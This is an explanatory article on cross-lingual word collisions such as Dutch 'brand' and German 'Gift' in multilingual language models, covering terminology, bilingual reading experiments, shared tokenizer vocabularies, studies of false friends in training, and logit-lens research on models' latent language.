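# Cross-lingual word collisions and misread instructions in language models

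## What a cross-lingual word collision is

A cross-lingual word collision (a collision, for short) is a written form that appears, exactly or nearly, in two languages a language model knows but has a different meaning in each. The standard example is "gift", which means a present in English and poison in German, where it is written "Gift". A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and chatbots run on such models. Large models learn from many languages together, so the same model learns both words and must use the surrounding text to tell which one is meant.

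Language models increasingly act on instructions as well as answer them, for example by sending a message or changing a file. If a model reads a word in the sense of the wrong language, it can carry out a request that nobody made. Linguists have long known about such words (the name "false friends" goes back to a 1928 French book, *Les Faux Amis*), and psychologists have spent decades timing how bilingual people read them. Research on language models is much newer. Most of it tests whether a model can tell two meanings apart, which is related to, but different from, testing whether it misreads instructions.

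### The family of look-alike words

Whether two look-alike words share a meaning is a separate question from whether they share an origin. Much of the confusion in the terminology comes from treating the two questions as one.

A *true cognate* is a word with a common origin, similar form and the same meaning in two languages. *Towards a distributed connectionist account of cognates and interlingual homographs* (Poort and Rodd, 2019) gives the example of "wolf" in Dutch and English. True cognates don't cause misread instructions, because a model that takes the Dutch "wolf" for the English word still gets the right meaning.

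A *false friend* is a word that looks or sounds alike in two languages but differs in meaning, whatever its origin. Spanish "embarazada" resembles "embarrassed" but means pregnant. If the spelling is identical in both languages, the false friend is also an *interlingual homograph*. Examples are Dutch "brand", which means fire, and "pagi", which means morning in Indonesian and stingray in Tagalog. *Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests language models on such words, takes its title from how the Indonesian greeting "selamat pagi" (good morning) reads in Tagalog. Only "pagi" matches exactly; the Tagalog word for thanks is "salamat".

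A *false cognate*, in the strict sense, is a word that resembles one in another language without sharing its origin. Many writers use the term loosely for any false friend. *Analysis of English-Spanish False Friends* (Inčiuraitė-Noreikienė and Šarkaitė, 2022) reports objections to this from linguists who count false cognates as one kind of false friend. English "red" and Spanish "red" (a net) are both false cognates and false friends. The word for dog in the Australian language Mbabaram is also "dog", by coincidence, so it is a false cognate of the English word but not a false friend.

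It can also be unclear whether two words share an origin. "Polisi" means "police" in Indonesian, from Dutch "politie", and "policy" in Malay, from English "policy". Cahyawijaya and colleagues give it as a pair with different origins, but that is true only of the most recent borrowing, because the Dutch and English words both go back to the Greek "politeia".

*Partial cognates* share a meaning in some contexts but not in others. Frunza and Inkpen (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Partial Cognates using Bilingual Bootstrapping*, give the example of French "facteur", which can mean "factor" or "postman". Malay "pelatih" can mean "trainer", as it does in Indonesian, but it can also mean "trainee". Because the shared meaning often fits the context, an Indonesian reader may not notice when a Malay writer means "trainee".

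Finally, a *loanword* is a word that one language has borrowed from another. Arabic and Hebrew, for example, both borrowed "sushi". *When Similar Means Different* (Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni, 2026) puts such pairs in a separate class because they are similar through parallel borrowing rather than common descent. Loanwords can be harmless, like "sushi", or false friends, like the two versions of "polisi".

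Researchers define "cognate" differently. Frunza and Inkpen require the two words to translate each other. Liang and colleagues require only a common origin, so the Hebrew word for bread and the Arabic word for meat, which come from one Semitic root, are both cognates and false friends. So are German "Gift" (poison) and English "gift", since the German word comes from the verb for giving and its old sense survives in "Mitgift" (dowry). A result about "cognates" in one paper may therefore cover pairs that another paper leaves out.

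### Tokens, embeddings and context

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words that the model handles as single units. The model represents each token by a list of numbers, its *embedding*, which starts out the same wherever the token occurs. If the Dutch "brand" and the English "brand" are the same token, they therefore start with the same list. The model then adjusts the list, layer by layer, according to the *context* (the other tokens in the text), so any difference between the two readings has to come from the context. In "de brand in de keuken" (the fire in the kitchen), the Dutch words on either side should shift the list towards the meaning "fire".

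### Three neighbouring problems

Words can also be ambiguous within one language. The English word "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and knowing that the text is English does not settle which is meant. Knowing the language usually does settle a collision, because each meaning belongs to a different language. Most collisions are therefore easy to resolve in an ordinary sentence. They are harder when the language is unclear, as in a one-word search, a file name, a column heading, or a message that mixes two languages (*code-switching*). Even so, Poort and Rodd conclude from their reading experiments that bilinguals seem to process interlingual homographs much as speakers of one language process unrelated meanings of one word.

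A second related problem is answering in the wrong language, as when someone writes in Indonesian and the model replies in English. Cahyawijaya and colleagues mention this alongside their work on false friends because both could come from a bias towards certain languages, but either can happen without the other. A model may understand every Indonesian word and still reply in English, which the user sees at once. It may also misread "pagi" as "morning" and continue in flawless Tagalog, which is much harder to notice.

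A model can also misread a word because it never learned one of the languages. If a model without any Tagalog reads "pagi" as "morning", the error doesn't come from competing meanings, since it learned only one, though the result is the same for the user. Cahyawijaya and colleagues use separate scores for how far a model's accuracy leans towards one of the two languages and how well it does in both. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions gets about half of them right in each language, so it shows no bias even though it understands nothing. To distinguish a collision from a gap in knowledge, one could test the word in a sentence that is clearly in one language. If the model gets the word right there but wrong elsewhere, it has a collision, and if it gets the word wrong everywhere, it doesn't know the word.

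### Where the boundary runs

German capitalises its nouns, so a careful German text has "Gift" where an English one has "gift". The strings differ, but they still count as a collision because a near match is enough and ordinary writing often removes the difference. English also capitalises words in headlines and at the start of sentences, and people often skip capitals when typing into a chat window. Cahyawijaya and colleagues used a similar standard, accepting English–German pairs that differ in a capital and Indonesian–Tagalog pairs that differ by one letter. One of their examples is "arm" and "Arm". The German noun "Arm" means the limb and is a true cognate of the English word, but the German adjective "arm" means poor, so dropping the noun's capital makes a true cognate look like a false friend.

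It can be unclear whether a Chinese word and a Japanese word have "the same form." The word for library is 图书馆 in Chinese and 図書館 in Japanese. A person immediately sees that the two are related, but the countries reformed their characters differently, and to a computer the words have no characters in common. This causes no misreading, since they mean the same thing. The pair 手纸 and 手紙 can be misread, because the Chinese word means toilet paper and the Japanese word means a letter that one sends. Only the first character matches when the Chinese word is written in simplified characters, but in traditional characters it is also 手紙, an exact match.

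Arabic and Hebrew share no letters, so the Hebrew word for bread and the Arabic word for meat resemble each other only in sound and root. Such pairs are false friends, but they become collisions in the sense used here only when someone writes both languages in Latin letters.

English "billion" and Spanish "billón" look almost the same but differ by a factor of a thousand. Larousse's *billion*, an English–Spanish dictionary entry, translates the modern English word as a thousand million and gives "billón", a million million, only for the dated British sense. The words are therefore true cognates in old British texts but false friends in new ones. The plural, "billones", lacks the accent that could alert a reader to the difference. People regularly confuse the two words. A Spanish report of a rumoured Google bid for Twitter put the price at "4 billones" of dollars instead of 4,000 million,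 when Google's market value was barely above 156,000 million. Only a reader who knows roughly what the company is worth would notice the mistake.

### How bilingual people read such words

The evidence mostly suggests that people who know both German and English don't switch German off when they read English. The standard account is the Bilingual Interactive Activation Plus (BIA+) model, which Dijkstra and Van Heuven published in 2002 in *The architecture of the bilingual word recognition system*. In this model, bilinguals have one mental dictionary for both languages. A string of letters activates every similar-looking word in either language, and activates common words more strongly. These candidates then activate their sounds and meanings. An interlingual homograph has two entries, one per language, which compete until one is selected. The label that marks a word as Dutch or English becomes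 active late, usually too late to help with the choice. Letters or accents that only one language uses can narrow the candidates early.

Dijkstra and Van Heuven cite an experiment with Dutch–English bilinguals as evidence of this competition. Participants saw one word at a time and had to press a button only if it was Dutch. Some of the words were homographs, such as "list", which means "trick" in Dutch. When a homograph was rare in Dutch, participants failed to respond about a quarter of the time, even though Dutch was their native language and they knew that some of the words belonged to both languages.

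Other experiments test meaning more directly. Poort and Rodd asked Dutch–English bilinguals whether two English words were related, such as "angel" and "heaven" ("angel" is Dutch for an insect's sting). The bilinguals responded 39 milliseconds more slowly to the homographs than to ordinary English words, while people who knew only English were not slowed. In a second experiment, participants were slower still if they had encountered the word in a Dutch sentence about 15 minutes earlier. Such words can cause errors as well as delays. *Interference and Inhibition in Bilingual Language Comprehension* (Durlik, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier Spanish–English study with pairs such as "toe" and "pie", which are unrelated in English, though "pie" is Spanish for foot. Participants made over three times as many errors on these pairs as on purely English ones. Durlik and colleagues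 found strong interference of the same kind in Polish teenagers with words such as "pies", which is Polish for dog. They also point out that BIA+ does not really explain how bilinguals resolve the conflict.

Researchers disagree about how much a sentence helps readers settle on the right meaning. Dijkstra and Van Heuven report that "gift" on its own made German speakers quicker to recognise the English word "poison", while "gift" at the end of an English sentence about an expensive present did not. In 2005 Elston-Güttler, Gunter and Kotz used similar sentences but first showed 48 German speakers a twenty-minute film, narrated in German for half of them and in English for the rest. The German meaning influenced only those who had heard the German narration, and only in the first half of the experiment. This suggests only that recent exposure to a language can make its meanings influence readers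 for a while, and that readers then adjust. Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, interpret the result more broadly, as strong support for the view that both meanings become active even in a wholly English context.

Eye-tracking results are also mixed. In *A time course analysis of interlingual homograph processing*, Hoversten and Traxler (2016) had Spanish–English bilinguals read whole English sentences and found that they initially reacted to a homograph just as English monolinguals did. The Spanish meaning seemed to come in later, when the English one made no sense. In *When sentence meaning biases another language* (2025), Tarin, Heranadez-Rivera and colleagues think word frequency may explain part of the disagreement, because some earlier studies had chosen words that are much more common in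 the other language. They tested 83 French–English bilinguals on words like "chat", French for cat. One group read English sentences that hinted at the French meaning, for example by mentioning a vet and a sick animal before the owner's "chat". This group spent longer in total on the homographs, and the delay also appeared in the neutral sentences mixed in with these. The more common the word was in French compared with English, the greater the interference.

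Tanwar and colleagues use BIA+ to interpret the behaviour of language models, and the parallels are suggestive: one store for all languages, a bias towards the more common word, and an influence from whatever came just before. This is still an analogy, because language models do not learn a second language at school as people do. All of these experiments tested people, and most measured how fast they responded.

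### From a shared form to a wrong action

Three separate things have to happen before a collision does damage. In an invented example, the manager of a Dutch firm that works half in English asks an assistant to "send everyone the brand protocol", meaning the fire drill, since "brand" is Dutch for "fire".

The first step is the shared form, and here it is "brand". Such forms are common, and almost all of them pass without trouble.

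In the second step, the model settles on the wrong meaning. Having both meanings available does not determine which one it settles on. Van Geffen (2020), in *Reducing Noise from Competing Neighbours*, found this with Multilink, a computer simulation of bilingual word recognition that descends from BIA+. Given the Dutch word "room" (cream) to translate into English, the simulation activated both "cream" and "room" and had no rule for selecting the right one. Making the candidates suppress each other was not enough, so van Geffen had to add a separate component that kept track of the translation task. The tests that Cahyawijaya and colleagues give to language models also concern this second step, though the model has to judge a sentence rather than act on one.

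The third step is that nothing alerts the user. If the assistant asks, "Do you mean the brand guidelines or the fire protocol?", the manager can clear up the confusion in a few seconds. If it shows a draft with the company logo on it, the manager will probably notice the mistake and correct it. But if it sends the logo rules to all staff and reports "protocol sent", the manager has no reason to check, because the report is true on either reading. The staff still don't know where the fire exits are. This is *silent reinterpretation*, which means acting on one reading of a request without telling the user that another was possible. A small, ordinary error is enough to cause it.

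## Shared tokens: how one vocabulary entry comes to serve two languages

A *tokenizer* is a program that splits text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Most multilingual models have a *shared vocabulary*, one list for all their languages, so the Dutch "brand" (fire) and the English "brand" can have the same number and the same embedding.

### How a tokenizer learns its list

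*Subword Mapping and Anchoring across Languages* (Vernikos and Popescu-Belis, 2021) describes the usual method for building a shared vocabulary, in which developers pool text from all the languages and run one algorithm over it. The best-known algorithm is byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts with single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size.

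Suppose a tiny corpus contains "and" ten times, "land" ten times and "brand" seven times, four of them in Dutch sentences and three in English ones. BPE would then go through these steps:

1. "a" and "n" are neighbours 27 times, as are "n" and "d". The algorithm takes the first pair and adds "an".
2. "an" and "d" are neighbours 27 times, so it adds "and".
3. "l" and "and" are neighbours ten times, so it adds "land".
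4. "b" and "r" are neighbours seven times, as are "r" and "and". The algorithm takes the first pair again and adds "br".
5. "br" and "and" are neighbours seven times, so it adds "brand".

The algorithm counts all seven occurrences of "brand" together because it has no information about language or meaning. If it had merged only pairs that occur at least five times, "brand" would still have become a token, although neither the Dutch word nor the English one is frequent enough alone. A spelling used in both languages is therefore more likely to become a single token than one that is equally common in one language but absent from the other.

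To split new text, the tokenizer repeats the same merges in the same order. The result depends only on the characters, so "brand" gets the same token in a Dutch sentence as in an English one. If a rarer word has no token of its own, the tokenizer splits it into the same pieces in both languages. The other common algorithm, the unigram method, instead starts with a long list of candidate pieces and discards the least useful, also without regard to language.

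Small differences in how two words are written can prevent them from sharing a token. A tokenizer that preserves capitals treats "Gift" and "gift" as different strings, while one that first converts everything to lower case makes them identical. An accent also changes the string, so "billón" and "billon" are tokenized differently. Many tokenizers store the space before a word as part of its token, so "brand" has a different token at the start of a message than in mid-sentence. This doesn't separate Dutch from English, since both languages put spaces between words.

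Words written in different scripts rarely share a vocabulary entry. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) describes a single BPE tokenizer with 100,000 entries for eight languages. The paper predicts high overlap only between languages that share a script, such as English and Spanish, and more overlap once all the text is converted to Latin letters or phonetic symbols. This conversion would presumably also create new collisions, because unrelated words that sound alike could end up with the same spelling.

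Related languages written in the same script share many spellings. In *Subword-Based Comparative Linguistics Across 242 Languages Using Wikipedia Glottosets*, Chelombitko, Hämäläinen and Komissarov (2026) compared the Wikipedia vocabularies of six Slavic languages that use Cyrillic. Among words with at least 100 occurrences, they found 26,939 forms that appear in two or more of the languages. They call all of these forms homographs, but the count includes surnames such as "димитров" (Dimitrov) and international words such as "катастрофа" (catastrophe). The number of false friends among them is unknown.

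Chelombitko and colleagues also report that tokenizers trained separately for each language split 48.7% of these forms differently. The share was 31.2% for Russian and Ukrainian, which are closely related, and 61.9% for Belarusian and Macedonian. For example, "заказала" has different meanings in Russian and Ukrainian, and the Ukrainian tokenizer cuts it into four pieces (за-ка-зал-а) while the Russian one cuts it into three (зака-зал-а). But a model with a shared vocabulary has only one tokenizer, which would cut "заказала" the same way every time, so the corresponding figure would be zero. The comparison also involved no language model, so it doesn't measure how often one misreads such a word.

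### What context has to do

A model learns a shared token's embedding from sentences in both languages, so the embedding probably mixes the two meanings, with more weight on whichever was more common in training. The model must then use the surrounding words to separate the meanings.

Most chatbots run on models that process text from left to right, which limits how much the surrounding words can help. Only the words before "brand" can change the numbers that represent it. If a message begins "brand in de keuken" (fire in the kitchen), no earlier words provide context. The model can still reach the right reading of the message, but only at the later words, whose representations can draw on all the text up to that point.

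Some evidence suggests that multilingual models are worse at this kind of sorting. In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, Trott and Rivière (2026) tested words that are ambiguous within one language, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". People had rated how closely related the two uses were, and the researchers checked how well those ratings matched the distance between a model's two representations of the word, using 24 models and about 1,500 sentence pairs in English and Spanish. The match was closer in later layers than in early ones, as one would expect if context works gradually, but it was weaker in multilingual models than in monolingual models at the same depth.

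Trott and Rivière found that multilingual tokenizers split words into more pieces, and that more splitting went with poorer performance. Models also did worse when they gave more attention to the word that settles the meaning ("marinated" or "friendly"), the opposite of what the researchers expected. All of these results are correlations. The models were an older kind that reads in both directions, which the researchers needed because the clue in their Spanish sentences came after the ambiguous word. The results are at best indirect evidence about collisions between languages.

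### Does sharing tokens do harm?

In 2021, Vernikos and Popescu-Belis suspected that "false positives" and "false negatives" in a shared vocabulary would limit *cross-lingual transfer*, a model's ability to apply in one language what it has learned in another. False positives are identical strings with different meanings. In German, for example, "die" is an article, "also" means "therefore" and "fast" means "almost". False negatives are words such as "and" and "und" that could usefully share an embedding but don't.

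The most careful test of the idea came four years later. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained 24 small models, each on English and one other language: Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili. Each model had 85 million parameters outside its embeddings and processed 6.6 billion tokens. For every language pair the researchers trained four models that differed in which tokens the two languages shared:

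- *Full overlap*: every token that occurs in both languages' texts.
- *High-similarity overlap*: only tokens with similar meanings in both.
- *Low-similarity overlap*: only tokens with dissimilar meanings.
- *No overlap*: none.

They did this by renumbering. All the models used the tokenizer of XLM-R, an established multilingual model with a vocabulary of about 250,000 entries. If N is the size of the vocabulary, x is a token's original number and O′ is the set of tokens to share, the new number x′ is:

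x′ = x + N, if the text is in the second language and x is not in O′

x′ = x, otherwise

Suppose "pie" is token 4,000 in English text. In Spanish text, where it means foot, it is also token 4,000 if it belongs to the shared set. Otherwise it becomes token 254,000, and the model learns a separate embedding for it. The text and the token boundaries are the same in both cases, so neither can explain a difference between the models.

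To sort tokens by meaning, Kallini and colleagues collected 100 occurrences of each token in each language, ran the sentences through XLM-R and averaged the resulting representations for each language. They ranked the tokens by how similar the two averages were and split the ranking in half to form a high-similarity set and a low-similarity set.

The researchers then trained each model on a task in English only and tested it in the other language. In XNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets about a third right. In XQuAD, the model must find the words in a passage that answer a question, and the F1 score gives partial credit for answers that partly match.

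| Second language | Full overlap | High-similarity | Low-similarity | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.59 / 52.84 | 73.99 / 48.60 | 74.55 / 51.57 | 42.67 / 7.45 |
| German | 69.44 / 45.06 | 69.98 / 45.32 | 69.30 / 41.79 | 35.01 / 5.09 |
| Turkish | 49.46 / 22.16 | 56.11 / 21.20 | 52.32 / 20.41 | 37.82 / 5.71 |
| Chinese | 63.29 / 26.10 | 60.42 / 23.56 | 55.87 / 14.24 | 36.35 / 2.70 |
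| Arabic | 61.32 / 29.58 | 61.14 / 28.96 | 49.40 / 9.46 | 32.93 / 6.14 |
| Swahili | 48.24 / – | 49.26 / – | 43.49 / – | 33.75 / – |

*XNLI accuracy / XQuAD F1 in the second language, in percent, from Kallini and colleagues. They ran no XQuAD test in Swahili.*

Sharing even the low-similarity tokens was much better than sharing none. It raised XNLI accuracy from 42.67% to 74.55% in Spanish, and from 32.93%, no better than guessing, to 49.40% in Arabic. Scores in English hardly changed. More sharing was usually better, but in Turkish full overlap did worse on XNLI than either partial setting.

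High-similarity tokens helped more than low-similarity ones in nine of the eleven comparisons, even though they were far less frequent. The two sets contain equally many tokens, but in Spanish the low-similarity tokens make up 67% of the running text and the high-similarity tokens 19%. The Arabic comparison is fairer because each set covers 8% to 10% of the text. The high-similarity model scored 61.14% on XNLI and the low-similarity model 49.40%, so similar meanings seem to matter.

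Kallini and colleagues also examined the models' middle layers. They took the 500 tokens whose meanings in the two languages were most similar and the 500 whose meanings were least similar, and measured how close each token's representation in English was to its representation in the other language. If a model keeps meanings apart, the first group's representations should be closer across languages. The researchers reported the difference as an effect size, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, which is positive when the tokens with similar meanings are closer.

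With full overlap, the effect size was positive for every language pair, between 1.3 and 2.5. With low-similarity overlap, it was about zero for Spanish and German, and between −1.6 and −1.0 for the other four. In those four models, tokens with unrelated meanings were closer together than tokens with similar meanings.

The negative values come from the low-similarity setting, where only the dissimilar tokens share an ID across languages and the similar ones have a separate ID in each. The comparison therefore shows how strongly a shared ID draws two meanings together, and in distant languages this effect outweighed similarity in meaning. An ordinary shared vocabulary is more like the full-overlap setting, where similar tokens were closer than dissimilar ones in all six pairs and the gap widened during training.

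### Why sharing can help and still blur meanings

Sharing dissimilar tokens improved the scores and also pushed unrelated meanings together. These findings are compatible, mainly because XNLI and XQuAD test whether a skill learned in English carries over to another language, not how a model reads false friends. A model could read the Spanish "pie" (foot) as a pastry every time and its score would drop very little, because few questions depend on such a word. Kallini and colleagues did not score the questions that do separately.

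The low-similarity set is the bottom half of a ranking, and it includes much more than false friends, which could not make up two-thirds of Spanish text. Most of that text must consist of very common tokens, probably grammatical words and word fragments, whose uses in the two languages differ somewhat but are still related. The ranking may also misplace false friends, because it relies on XLM-R, which has a shared vocabulary too and may represent their two meanings as more similar than they are.

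An experiment by Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, supports this reading. They trained a model on two copies of English, treated as separate languages. The second copy used the same token numbers as the first, but shuffled, so each number stood for a different piece of text in each copy. Facts learned from one copy did not transfer to the other, just as when the copies shared no token numbers. Since sharing tokens with no common meaning gave no benefit, the gains from low-similarity tokens probably came from those whose meanings partly agree, although recalling facts is a different test from XNLI.

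Similarity between a model's representations of two languages is a poor guide to transfer between them. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 one-billion-parameter models on one or two languages each and varied only the tokenizer. When the tokenizer gave the second language a fairer share of the vocabulary, sentences and their translations became much more similar in the first half of the model's layers, but the benefit of training on both languages barely changed. Averaged over the language pairs, the benefit with each tokenizer was within half a percentage point of the overall mean. The study measured how well the models predicted text, not how they performed on tasks, but it suggests that poorly aligned representations need not ruin transfer.

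The finding that false friends are "not foes" means that developers who want transfer between languages should keep shared tokens in the vocabulary, but it doesn't show that a model interprets the shared words correctly.

### Real false friends and the effect of frequency

In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) assembled annotated lists of 511 Dutch–English false friends and 2,806 "friends", their term for cognates and loanwords with the same meaning. They left out words that belong in both groups, such as "monster", which in Dutch can mean either a monster or a sample.

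The researchers trained four small models on about 400 million tokens, three-quarters of them Dutch, to imitate a Dutch speaker who learns English later. In the first model, all words spelled the same in both languages shared one embedding across the two. In the second, only friends (words that also have the same meaning) shared an embedding, and in the third, only false friends (words that differ in meaning) did. In the fourth, every word had a separate embedding for each language. Names and punctuation shared embeddings in all four models.

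As a measure of difficulty they used *surprisal*, which depends on the probability p that the model gives to a word w after the words before it:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | context)

A word with a probability of one-half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one-eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. Psychologists use this measure because people tend to read improbable words more slowly. The model received test sentences from experiments with Dutch–English bilinguals. One began "De beelden van de…" (the images of the…) and continued with either the false friend "brand" or the control word "kogel" (bullet), which exists only in Dutch.

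Škrjanec and colleagues found that whenever friends and false friends had a common embedding, both had lower surprisal than the control words. With separate embeddings, neither differed significantly from the controls. A common embedding thus made words easier to predict even when their meanings differed, the opposite of what we would expect if competing meanings made a word harder to process.

Frequency seems to be the reason for the false friends' advantage. A shared embedding is updated every time the word occurs in either language, so English sentences about brands also make "brand" more likely in Dutch ones. When the researchers accounted for the word's frequency in both languages, the estimated advantage of false friends fell from −1.3 to −0.6 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). English frequency helped to predict surprisal even though the sentences were Dutch. However,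 the control words never occur in English, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of being a control word from the effect of having a low English frequency.

Surprisal measures how improbable a particular string is under a model, and the string "brand" is the same whichever meaning the model assigns to it. Škrjanec and colleagues similarly suggest that surprisal in neutral sentences mostly reflects the word form. Their experiment therefore doesn't measure misreading, even though it uses real false friends.

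A second, more direct measurement compared each word's representation in Dutch sentences with its representation in English sentences, in the last of the model's twelve layers. With a shared embedding, the two representations were similar even for false friends, although the preceding words looked quite different in the two languages. With separate embeddings, they were far apart. This agrees with what Kallini and colleagues saw in distant languages, and it suggests that context in these small models did not fully undo the effect of sharing an embedding. It doesn't show that the models got the meaning wrong, since similar representations can still contain enough information to tell two senses apart.

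The model that shared only friends came closest to human readers, because it showed an advantage for friends but not for false friends. However, the human experiment on false friends, a master's thesis with 32 sentence pairs, found no effect. The model therefore matches a null result and does not reproduce the slower responses that Poort and Rodd measured in Dutch–English bilinguals.

### Separate entries as a remedy

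Giving "brand" a separate entry for each language would fix the collision, but doing this for the whole vocabulary can stop knowledge from crossing between languages. Gaber and colleagues tested this in the same series of experiments, using two copies of English with no token numbers in common. They inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text and compared how much a model gained from training on a fact in the other copy with how much it gained from training on it in the same copy. A score of 100% would mean that both were equally useful. The result was −2.6%, which is zero within the margin of error, and a model with seven billion parameters did no better.

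The same is true of grammar. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text with sentences such as "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", where the verb agrees with its subject rather than the nearest noun. They then continued training on English text without such sentences. Some of the rule carried over when both texts were English and used the same token numbers, but not when the numbers differed.

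However, separate entries don't always cause this loss. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis's comparison included an earlier method called RAMEN, which gives the second language its own full set of embeddings but starts each one from English words with similar meanings. RAMEN scored 76.5% on Spanish XNLI, against 70.0% for a model that shared identical strings. Likewise, when Gaber and colleagues started the two copies of English with identical embeddings and let them develop separately, the score rose from about zero to 78.6%. The main problem seems to be that models don't learn on their own which entries correspond.

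Another option is to separate only the false friends and leave everything else shared. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis tried something like this with Subword Mapping and Anchoring across Languages (SMALA), which compares how words are used in each language and shares an embedding only between close translations. When they used it just to separate false friends, XNLI accuracy fell in four of five languages (from 64.4% to 61.7% in German) and rose only in Greek. When they instead joined words that look different but mean the same, German accuracy rose to 70.0%. To explain the drop, they suggest that context may already have been resolving the false friends, or that their automatic method may have picked out the wrong words.

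SMALA's translation tests suggest that models use context to work out what a shared token means. Even on sentences in which more than half of the tokens were false positives or false negatives, SMALA made practically no difference to translation between English and German. It did better when translating from Russian and Arabic, but those tests covered only 49 and 141 sentences, respectively. Those languages share few spellings with English, so the gain probably came from joining tokens that are translations of each other.

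When the two copies of English shared only the most frequent 2% of the vocabulary, the score still reached 59.9%, because those tokens made up half of the text. Most of the benefit of sharing thus comes from common tokens. Separating a few hundred rare ones should therefore do little harm, but some false friends, including "die" and "also", are very common.

A compromise is to share part of each embedding. When Gaber and colleagues tied half of the numbers in each pair of embeddings, knowledge transfer between the copies of English reached 82.7%. Partial sharing worked much less well for real languages. The researchers replaced Arabic words with English translations and tied each one to the matching English word. Tying half of each embedding gave a score of 1.7%, and even complete sharing gave 12.6%. They tied words with the same meaning, so the result doesn't show what partial sharing would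 do for false friends.

Al Kautsar and Koto (2025) propose a more thorough redesign in *Parallel Tokenizers*. Each language has its own tokenizer, translations of the same word get the same number, and an extra embedding marks the language of the text. Two identical strings with different translations can then have different numbers. In tests on African and Indonesian languages, the average score for classifying sentiment, emotion and hate speech rose from 62.24 to 63.16. The new tokenizers also cut words into fewer pieces, 1.57 on average instead of 1.89, which could explain the gain. Al Kautsar and Koto list false cognates among the problems they want to solve, but these scores don't show whether the model reads false cognates better.

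All the remedies that separate identical strings require the language of the text to be identified before the model reads it. In Al Kautsar and Koto's design a label selects the tokenizer, and in Kallini and colleagues' formula the language is one of the conditions. Identifying the language is easy for a long text in one language, but there the context usually settles the meaning anyway. The manager who writes "send everyone the brand protocol" is using the Dutch word for fire in an English sentence. A label for the whole sentence would select the English "brand", whose embedding has never been trained on the sense of fire. A shared token would at least leave both meanings available, so separate entries could make the mistake more likely in mixed-language texts, where collisions are hardest to resolve. Labelling each word would avoid this, but only if the language of "brand" had already been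 identified.

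## How a model settles which language a word belongs to

With a shared vocabulary, nothing in the input marks "brand" as Dutch or English, so the model has to separate the two meanings in its layers. Researchers who look inside multilingual models have mostly searched for the *latent language*, the language whose words a model's intermediate layers most resemble, whatever the input or output language. In many models it is English, at least by some measures. Most of these studies track the language a model is about to write in, so they don't show that an ambiguous word will get its English meaning. No published study seems to have followed an interlingual homograph through the layers to see which meaning it gets.

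### Reading the middle layers

After its last layer, a model has a list of numbers for each position in the text. It multiplies this list by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The *logit lens*, a method from 2020, applies this final step to an earlier layer, as though the model ended there. If h is the list of numbers after that layer and U is the matrix, the probability of token t is

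P(t) = exp((Uh)ₜ) / Σₛ exp((Uh)ₛ)

where (Uh)ₜ is the score of t and the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model has to translate the French "fleur" (flower) into Chinese and can choose from only three tokens: "flower", "花" (the Chinese word) and "fleur". If their scores after a middle layer are 3, 1 and 0, the lens gives "flower" 84%, "花" 11% and "fleur" 4%. If the scores after the last layer are 0, 4 and 0, "花" gets 96% and the model writes it.

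These scores are invented, but *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. The prompts were short and had one obvious next word. One type gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word left untranslated. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word became more likely only near the end. The same happened when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, with no translation involved.

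Wendler and colleagues considered two explanations. The model might translate its input into English, work in English and translate the result back. Or its middle layers might represent concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, because most of the training text was English. They favoured the second explanation, in part because the directions of the middle layers' activations only partly matched those of any tokens.

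They excluded collisions from the start. The lens can't show which language a token belongs to if several languages use it, so they dropped German, French and Russian words that began with the same token as their English translation.

### How English are the middle layers?

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied whole sentences rather than single words. They had four newer models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word had appeared in the lens at an intermediate layer. In Mandarin, it had appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. English equivalents appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for small grammatical words. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake"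 and "sun" in English, but no English equivalents for "du" and "le".

Schut and colleagues also used *steering*, which means adding a list of numbers to a model's internal state to change its output. For example, adding the difference between the states for "love" and "hate" pushes a text towards love. Steering towards a topic worked best with numbers taken from English sentences, even when the model was writing in another language. This is better evidence than the lens alone because it shows that English-derived states affect what the model writes. But it concerns the topic of a sentence, and the researchers say they could not determine whether the model had gone through English for homographs such as "water", which is the same word in Dutch and English.

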